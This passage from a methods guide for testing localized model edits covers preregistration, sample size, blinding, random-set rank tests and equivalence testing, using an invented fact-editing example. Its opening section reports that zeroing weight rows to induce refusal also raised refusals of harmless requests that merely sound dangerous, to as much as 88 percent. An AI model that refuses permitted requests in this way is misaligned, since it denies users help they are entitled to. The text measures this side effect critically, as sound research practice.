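In the second test, the team tried to make the instruction-tuned model refuse harmful requests. They scored each row by how much it favoured compliance on harmful prompts compared with matched harmless ones, subtracted a penalty for rows important to ordinary text, and zeroed the top-scoring rows. For each kind of harm, three random masks removed equally many rows from every layer. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests refused.

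| Kind of harm | Rows removed | LRP rows | Random rows, average | Random rows, highest | Placement effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 81.4 | 27.4 | 38.6 | +54.0 |
| Crime | 2% | 92.6 | 26.4 | 36.0 | +66.2 |
| Adult | 1% | 49.8 | 4.3 | 8.0 | +45.5 |
| Medical | 10% | 76.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 | +76.5 |
| Legal | 10% | 56.0 | 0.5 | 1.4 | +55.5 |

Here the choice of rows within layers mattered a great deal. None of the three random masks came close, though three is a small sample. The team also tested a separate random selector, choosing its settings by the same rule as for LRP. It gave refusal rates between 5 and 38 percent, so poor tuning of the random arm doesn't explain the gap.

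The placement effects overstate how much the edit improved the model. The unedited model already refused 48.8 percent of hateful requests, so the LRP edit raised that rate by about 33 percentage points, while the random masks lowered it. The layer-matched masks also had no penalty for choosing rows needed for ordinary text. Part of LRP's lead may therefore come from avoiding those rows rather than from finding the ones that govern refusal. Drawing random rows only from those with similarly low importance for ordinary text would separate these two effects.

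This matters most for medical and legal requests, where zeroing a tenth of the rows wrecked the model's general abilities even with LRP, and accuracy on school maths problems fell to zero. The edits for hate and crime did less damage but still lowered maths accuracy by 22 to 34 points. They also raised refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous from 30 percent to between 57 and 88 percent. The experiment had no prompting or fine-tuning arm, so it can't show whether zeroing rows is a sensible way to get refusals.

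The LRP rows are not the only ones that work. The top 1 percent of rows under LRP and the top 1 percent under integrated gradients shared only 3 to 6 percent of their combined rows, yet removing either set made the model refuse. Eswar and colleagues therefore claim that their rows are sufficient and specific, but not that they are necessary.

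## Randomizing, blinding and analysing the experiment

This section uses an invented example. A researcher uses attribution patching to choose which six of a model's 32 MLP blocks to edit when changing facts. The matched random arm uses 39 other sets of six blocks. The simple-rule arm uses six adjacent middle blocks that an earlier paper recommended for a different model. In every arm, the researcher edits each of 200 test facts in its own fresh copy of the model. A fact's score is the share of rephrased and multiple-choice questions that the edited model answers with the new fact, minus the share of neighbouring facts that the model has lost. The unedited model scores about zero.

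| Arm | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full-parameter | 0.42 |
| Matched random, average of 39 sets | 0.55 |
| Simple-rule | 0.60 |
| Targeted | 0.61 |

The targeted arm beats full-parameter training by 0.19, an improvement of 45 percent. How much of that the researcher may credit to localization depends on the way the experiment was run, which should follow this order:

1. Write down the claim, the arms, the primary outcome, the margin and the analysis.
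2. Divide the facts into three groups.
3. Localize on the first group, and draw the random sets from a recorded seed.
4. Tune every arm on the second group, with the arm labels hidden.
5. Edit and grade the third group, with the labels still hidden.
6. Reveal the labels and run the analysis as written.

### Fixing the plan in advance

Preregistration means recording the plan, with a date that others can check, before collecting the results. It matters most when experiments are easy to rerun. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, ran 2,430 versions of one experiment on whether an arbitrary number shifts a language model's later estimates towards it, varying choices such as the model, the system prompt and the treatment of outliers. An editing experiment involves just as many choices. In Vaccaro's experiment, the measured effect ranged from strongly positive to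 strongly negative, so someone reporting a single version could have announced a human-like bias, no bias or a reversed one.

For the invented example, the plan would contain:

- the comparisons, in order: targeted against random sets, then targeted against the simple rule
- the primary outcome, which is the score defined above
- the margin, 0.03, which is the smallest improvement that would repay the work of localizing
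- the numbers of facts and random sets, and the candidate settings for tuning
- the treatment of crashed runs and unclassifiable answers
- the exact version and prompt of any language model that grades the answers
- a list of what the researcher had already tried in pilot runs

The margin must be justified. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives a clinical example, in which patients with back pain begin to feel "slightly better" after a drop of 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre pain scale. Models don't feel such changes, so the margin has to be based on what the improvement is worth to whoever will use the edit.

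Even a minor tuning rule can decide a result. In *Characterize Then Distill*, Saha Roy (2026) trained small language models to assign diagnosis codes to hospital records. The training guided either the attention heads that localization had ranked highest or a random set of heads. In both arms, the tuning rule treated settings within 0.004 of the best validation score as tied and chose between them using a second measure. The runner-up trailed the best score by 0.00402 in the targeted arm and 0.00418 in the random arm. A tie band of 0.005 would have selected a different setting in both arms. Because Saha Roy had locked the band beforehand, the test results could not have influenced it.

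A plan also needs proof of its date. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) publishes a hash of its plan, a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. But only the project's private repository records the time, so readers can check the plan's wording but not when it was frozen. Filing the plan in a public registry solves this. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) goes further and lists every registered prediction as passed, failed or, if a measurement failed its own validity check, unscoreable. An editing experiment whose positive control fails should be listed as unscoreable too.

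None of this is standard practice yet. *Reproducibility* (2025) says that AI research venues do not require preregistration. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) traces preregistration in machine learning to a 2020 NeurIPS workshop that reviewed protocols before any results existed, and to a lightweight 2023 template.

### How many facts to test

The researcher should compare two arms fact by fact, subtracting one score from the other before averaging. Some facts are hard to edit anywhere, and the subtraction removes that shared difficulty. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls the resulting gain in precision "free". If s is the standard deviation of the paired differences and d is the smallest difference worth detecting, the number of facts needed is

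n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · s²/d² ≈ 7.85 s²/d²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, and the 0.84 to a power of 80 percent, which is the chance of detecting a true difference of size d.

In the example, pilot runs gave s = 0.12, so detecting a difference of 0.03 takes 7.85 × 0.0144/0.0009, or about 126 facts. If the scores within each arm have a standard deviation of 0.20, testing the arms on different facts would take about 700 facts per arm. The researcher uses 200 paired facts because showing that two arms are practically equal takes somewhat more data than detecting a difference.

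Small samples can be very misleading. Saha Roy first compared two training methods on 20 hospital records and found nearly equal scores of 0.685 and 0.677. On 150 records, the scores were 0.541 and 0.628, which reversed the order, and Saha Roy withdrew the earlier interpretation.

The formula holds only if the facts are independent. If the 200 facts are five statements about each of 40 athletes, and the model handles one athlete's name oddly, that will affect all five statements about that athlete. With a correlation of 0.5 between differences for the same athlete, 200 facts carry about as much information as 67 independent ones. The standard error should then be calculated with athletes, rather than facts, as the independent units, which is called clustering. On one reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that clustering made the standard error three times as large.

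### Three groups of facts

A researcher who localizes and tests on the same facts can't tell a good location from one that happens to suit those facts. Tuning needs separate facts too, so the example uses 100 facts for localization, 20 for tuning and 200 for testing. Facts about the same subject stay in the same group, since an edit that works for one statement about an athlete may well work for another.

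In the Mechanist study of attention heads that handle beliefs, Wang and colleagues used 227 propositions to locate the heads and another 149 to test their intervention. Of the test propositions, 91 came from fields that the first set did not cover, such as medicine and astronomy. This is more demanding than a random split because the intervention had to work on unfamiliar subjects. A researcher planning such a test should also include propositions from familiar fields, as Wang and colleagues did. Otherwise a failure could mean either that the heads were poorly located or that their location doesn't carry over to new subjects.

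Splitting the facts this way works when the same target set is used for every fact. If each fact is localized separately, the researcher has to split the prompts instead, using some wordings of a fact for causal tracing, others for tuning, and wordings and question formats not used in either step for the final score.

### Drawing the sets and hiding the labels

A random number generator produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called its seed. The researcher records one seed in the plan, uses it to draw all 39 sets before any training, and keeps every set, even if one looks odd or gives a surprising score. Anyone with the seed and the code can reproduce the sets.

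Cousins and colleagues explain that placebo-controlled trials are well regarded because everyone involved is blinded, and a model-editing team can do much of this with a short script. The script gives each target set a code name and stores the key where the person tuning the edits can't see it. That person will still be able to identify the full-parameter arm because it uses more memory. Blinding matters most for comparisons among the located, simple-rule and random sets, which all contain six MLP blocks and so look alike as long as the script hides the layer numbers.

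Some teams will prefer an automatic tuning rule, so that a researcher's hopes can't influence the settings. Either way, each random set needs its own tuning, like the located set. Trying six learning rates on 20 facts takes 120 edits per set. With three single arms and 39 random sets, the example needs 5,040 edits for tuning and 8,400 for testing. This is practical if each edit takes seconds. For slower edits, using 19 random sets would cut the total from 13,440 edits to 7,040.

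Grading should be blinded too. A script should remove the arm labels, mix the answers from all arms and pass them to the grader in random order, whether the grader is a person or a language model. The team should decide all exclusions before seeing the arm labels. The analyst can write and debug the analysis code on data with shuffled labels, so that no choice in the code depends on which arm is ahead.

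Hardware can also affect the comparison. Saha Roy measured one trained model on two types of graphics processor, and the medians differed by 0.006, more than the gap between models trained from three different seeds. If the targeted arm runs on one machine and the random arm on another, the measured placement effect will include any such difference. Assigning runs to machines at random prevents this. The team should also keep the training logs so that others can check how each arm was carried out. Three of the surgical trials reviewed by Cousins and colleagues filmed operations for a similar purpose.

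### What counts as the sample size

Results vary for at least three reasons: some facts are easier to edit, some training runs go better than others, and some random sets are better places to edit. A large sample of facts, runs or sets doesn't make up for a small sample of either of the others.

| Claim | One observation | Number in the example |
|---|---|---|
| The located set does better than the rule's set on facts like these | A fact, or a cluster of related facts | 200 |
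| The located set is better than a randomly drawn set | A random set | 39 |
| The training procedure gives this result dependably | A training run | 200 per set, one for each fact |
| The localization method finds good sets in general | A separate localization, in another model or for another task | 1 |

Training runs that differ only in their seed can score very differently. *Projected Distillation* (2026) reports three such runs of one method, which scored 0.749, 0.311 and 0.688 on a set of maths problems. Sampling new answers from a single trained model moved the score by only about 0.006, so an error bar based only on that variation would have greatly overstated the method's reliability.

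Resampling the test questions doesn't solve this. As *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) explains, it shows how a result might change with other questions but treats the trained models as fixed. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026) notes the converse, that a comparison across seeds treats the questions as fixed. The two sources have to be combined. For a difference between two arms,

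standard error² ≈ s²/n + t²/k

where s is the standard deviation across n facts, and t is the standard deviation of the difference across k pairs of training runs.

In the example, every fact has its own training run, so s already includes differences between runs. An unlearning experiment usually removes all its facts in one run. With the same 200 facts and s = 0.12, but only three pairs of runs with t = 0.02, the standard error would rise from 0.0085 to 0.0143. Testing a million facts would reduce it only to 0.0115, because the remaining uncertainty comes from having only three pairs of runs.

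The choice of random set can matter as much. Xu switched off random attention heads in Pythia 1B as a control, and the model's accuracy at continuing a repeated pattern rose from 4 to 36 percent. Across eight further random draws, accuracy averaged 8 percent. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026), switching off heads chosen for a sequence task lowered the same model's score by 38 percentage points. Switching off matched random sets lowered it by an average of 21 points across ten sets, with a standard deviation of 29.5, and by 73 points in the worst case.

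Saha Roy separated the last two sources. Changing only the order of training moved the main measure by 0.021, while changing the random heads moved it by up to 0.058. After equal tuning, the targeted arm beat one fixed set of random heads by 0.065, with a 95 percent interval of 0.053 to 0.077. That interval accounts for variation between hospital records but not between sets of random heads. In earlier runs without equal tuning, one of three random sets had matched the targeted arm. Saha Roy therefore limits the claim to the one set and warns that training with three seeds is not the same as testing three sets of random heads.

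### Ranking the located set among the random ones

To test the placement effect, the researcher ranks the located set among the random ones:

p = (1 + number of random sets scoring at least as well) / (1 + number of random sets)

If localization were no better than a random draw, the located set would be just another random set, equally likely to take any rank among the 40 sets. Its chance of coming first or second would then be 2 in 40.

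In the example, one of the 39 random sets reaches 0.61, so p = 2/40 = 0.05. This just meets a threshold of "0.05 or less", which the plan must specify. If one more random set had scored as well, p would have been 0.075. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(1 + number of random sets), which is 0.05 with 19 sets and 0.025 with 39. With fewer than 19, even a located set that beats every random set can't meet the 0.05 threshold.

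A common mistake is to leave out the ones added to the numerator and denominator of the p-value. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that this makes false positives more frequent. Suppose a researcher draws 20 random sets and accepts a result if at most one of them does as well, since 1/20 = 0.05. The real false-positive rate is 2/21, or 9.5 percent. The mistaken formula also gives a p-value of exactly zero when no random set does as well, even though 20 draws cannot rule out every possible set.

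The formula is exact only under certain conditions, which *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) sets out for the closely related case of shuffled data. For target sets, the main condition is that under the null hypothesis the located set could itself have been one of the random draws. Unequal tuning violates this condition. Drawing random sets only from components that localization rejected also violates it, though to a lesser degree, and the p-value is then approximate.

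A test across the 200 facts would have given a far more impressive figure. If the paired differences between the targeted arm and the random average also have a standard deviation of 0.12, the placement effect of 0.06 is about seven standard errors from zero. That shows beyond reasonable doubt that this set beats the average random set on facts like these. But about one random set in 40 did equally well, so a test across facts alone can't show that localization did better than a lucky random draw.

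### Dividing up the gain

The simple rule allows the researcher to split the placement effect in two. With V for the average score,

V(targeted) − V(full) = [V̄(random) − V(full)] + [V(rule) − V̄(random)] + [V(targeted) − V(rule)]

0.19 = 0.13 + 0.05 + 0.01

About two-thirds of the gain came from restricting the edit to six MLP blocks, regardless of which layers they were in. Another quarter came from choosing middle layers, which required no interpretability work on this model. Localization added 0.01 beyond the middle-layer rule, or 5 percent of the total gain.

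The split describes the averages, and each part has its own uncertainty. The 0.05 attributed to the rule depends partly on which random sets were drawn. If their scores have a standard deviation of 0.03, which is consistent with one of the 39 sets reaching 0.61, the average of the 39 is typically off by about 0.005.

### Showing that two arms are practically equal

The final 0.01 is not statistically significant. Its standard error is 0.12/√200 = 0.0085, and its 95 percent interval runs from −0.007 to 0.027. A result can fail to reach significance because the difference is negligible or because the experiment was too small or noisy to detect it, and the p-value doesn't distinguish the two. Many papers would still conclude that the two arms performed equally well, a misinterpretation that *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) describes as one of the most widespread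 in science.

Equivalence testing checks whether the difference between the arms is small enough to ignore. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains the usual procedure, which uses two one-sided tests. One checks whether the data rule out a difference of −0.03 or lower, and the other whether they rule out 0.03 or higher. If both succeed at the 5 percent level, the researcher may treat the arms as equal for practical purposes. An equivalent check is whether the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −0.03 and 0.03. The interval is 90 percent rather than 95 because each test allows a 5 percent error on its own side.

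In the example, the 90 percent interval is 0.01 ± 1.645 × 0.0085, or about −0.004 to 0.024. It lies inside the margin, so localization and the simple rule are equivalent for this purpose. The next table shows what the same average difference of 0.01 would mean with fewer or more facts.

| Facts | 90 percent interval | 95 percent interval | Significant difference? | Equivalent within 0.03? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
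| 50 | −0.018 to 0.038 | −0.023 to 0.043 | No | No |
| 200 | −0.004 to 0.024 | −0.007 to 0.027 | No | Yes |
| 2,000 | 0.006 to 0.014 | 0.005 to 0.015 | Yes | Yes |

The result is "not significant" with either 50 or 200 facts, but with 50 it is inconclusive. With 2,000 facts the difference is real but too small to matter. The psychology study *That’s just like, your opinion, man* allows for this last outcome in its analysis plan and describes such effects as "too small to care about".

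The result depends on the margin. With a margin of 0.02, the example would fail, because the interval reaches 0.024. A researcher who picked the margin after seeing the interval could make almost any result pass or fail. The result also depends on chance. An experiment with 200 facts would establish equivalence about 94 percent of the time if the true difference were zero, and about 76 percent of the time if it were 0.01. Establishing equivalence with 80 percent power takes about 137 facts when the true difference is zero, compared with 126 for detecting a difference of 0.03.

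The upper limit is enough to test whether the rule can replace localization, as in a non-inferiority trial. Showing equivalence also requires the lower limit, to rule out localization doing noticeably worse than the rule.

Saha Roy reports an informative null result from a preregistered test of whether guiding the attention of located heads made a model more likely to change its diagnosis code when the evidence in a record changed. The plan set 0.10 as the smallest effect of interest. Over 33 cases, the difference from ordinary training was 0.019, with a 95 percent interval of −0.023 to 0.061. The data therefore exclude a benefit of 0.10, but not one of 0.05.

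The near-tie between circuit-based and random selection in Seth and colleagues' BoolQ experiments is harder to interpret. If two arms disagree on a quarter of the 300 questions, s is about 0.5, and one comparison can reliably detect only differences of about 0.08 or more. Averaging the 16 comparisons lowers that threshold, but if they share the same questions, it does so by less than it would with independent sets of questions. The average is good evidence against a large benefit but much weaker evidence against a benefit of two or three percentage points.

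### Testing several differences at once

Four arms make six pairs, and a researcher who tests all six at the 5 percent level will often find a significant difference by chance. The software library *evalci* (2026) corrects for this by adjusting the p-values of every pair of models, including pairs the user might prefer not to report. One of its methods, Holm's, compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, which is 0.0083 for six tests. A rank test would need at least 119 random sets to get a p-value that low.

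If the plan fixes the order of the superiority tests, each can use the full 5 percent level rather than splitting it. The researcher first tests the targeted arm against the random sets, then tests it against the simple rule only if the first test succeeds. The remaining comparisons and the secondary outcomes are exploratory, and the paper should label them that way.

### From results to conclusions

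The next table applies only if the edit worked, each arm had equal tuning, and a positive control showed that the experiment could detect a real difference. "Beats" means passing the planned test.

| Pattern of results | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|
| Targeted beats full-parameter; there are no other edited arms | Restriction and placement together helped; localization may have added nothing |
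| Targeted beats random sets; there is no simple-rule arm | Location matters, but a cheap rule might have found it |
| Targeted beats random sets and is equivalent to the rule (the worked example) | Location matters, and the rule is enough to choose it |
| Targeted beats random sets; its interval against the rule includes both zero and the margin | Location matters; whether localization is worth its cost is unknown |
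| Targeted beats random sets and beats the rule, but its interval against the rule includes the margin | Localization improves on the rule, perhaps by too little to repay the work |
| Targeted beats random sets, and its whole interval against the rule lies above the margin | Localization is worth using for this edit, in this model, on facts of this kind |
| Targeted is equivalent to the random average | Localization gave no worthwhile gain over choosing at random |
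| Targeted does not beat random sets; the interval for the difference includes the margin | No conclusion about localization |
| Targeted does reliably worse than random sets | This localization method chose poor places for this edit |
| Any tie when the positive control has failed | No conclusion; the experiment could not have detected a difference |

The example's result applies only to one model and one located set. To claim that attribution patching in general does no better than the middle-layer rule, the researcher would have to repeat the experiment in several models and treat each model as one observation.

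A reader can judge a published claim for localized editing with these questions:

1. Is there a matched random arm, with at least 19 draws if the paper reports a rank test?
2. Is there a simple rule that the researchers fixed before seeing the results?
3. Did every arm get the same search for good settings?
4. Did localization, tuning and testing use different facts or, for fact-by-fact localization, different prompts?
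5. Did the graders work without knowing the arms?
6. Does the sample size count the right thing for the claim: facts, training runs, random sets or models?
7. If the paper reports a tie, does the interval exclude every difference that would matter?
8. Did a positive control show that the experiment could detect a real effect?
9. Can a reader check that the outcome, the margin and the analysis came before the results?
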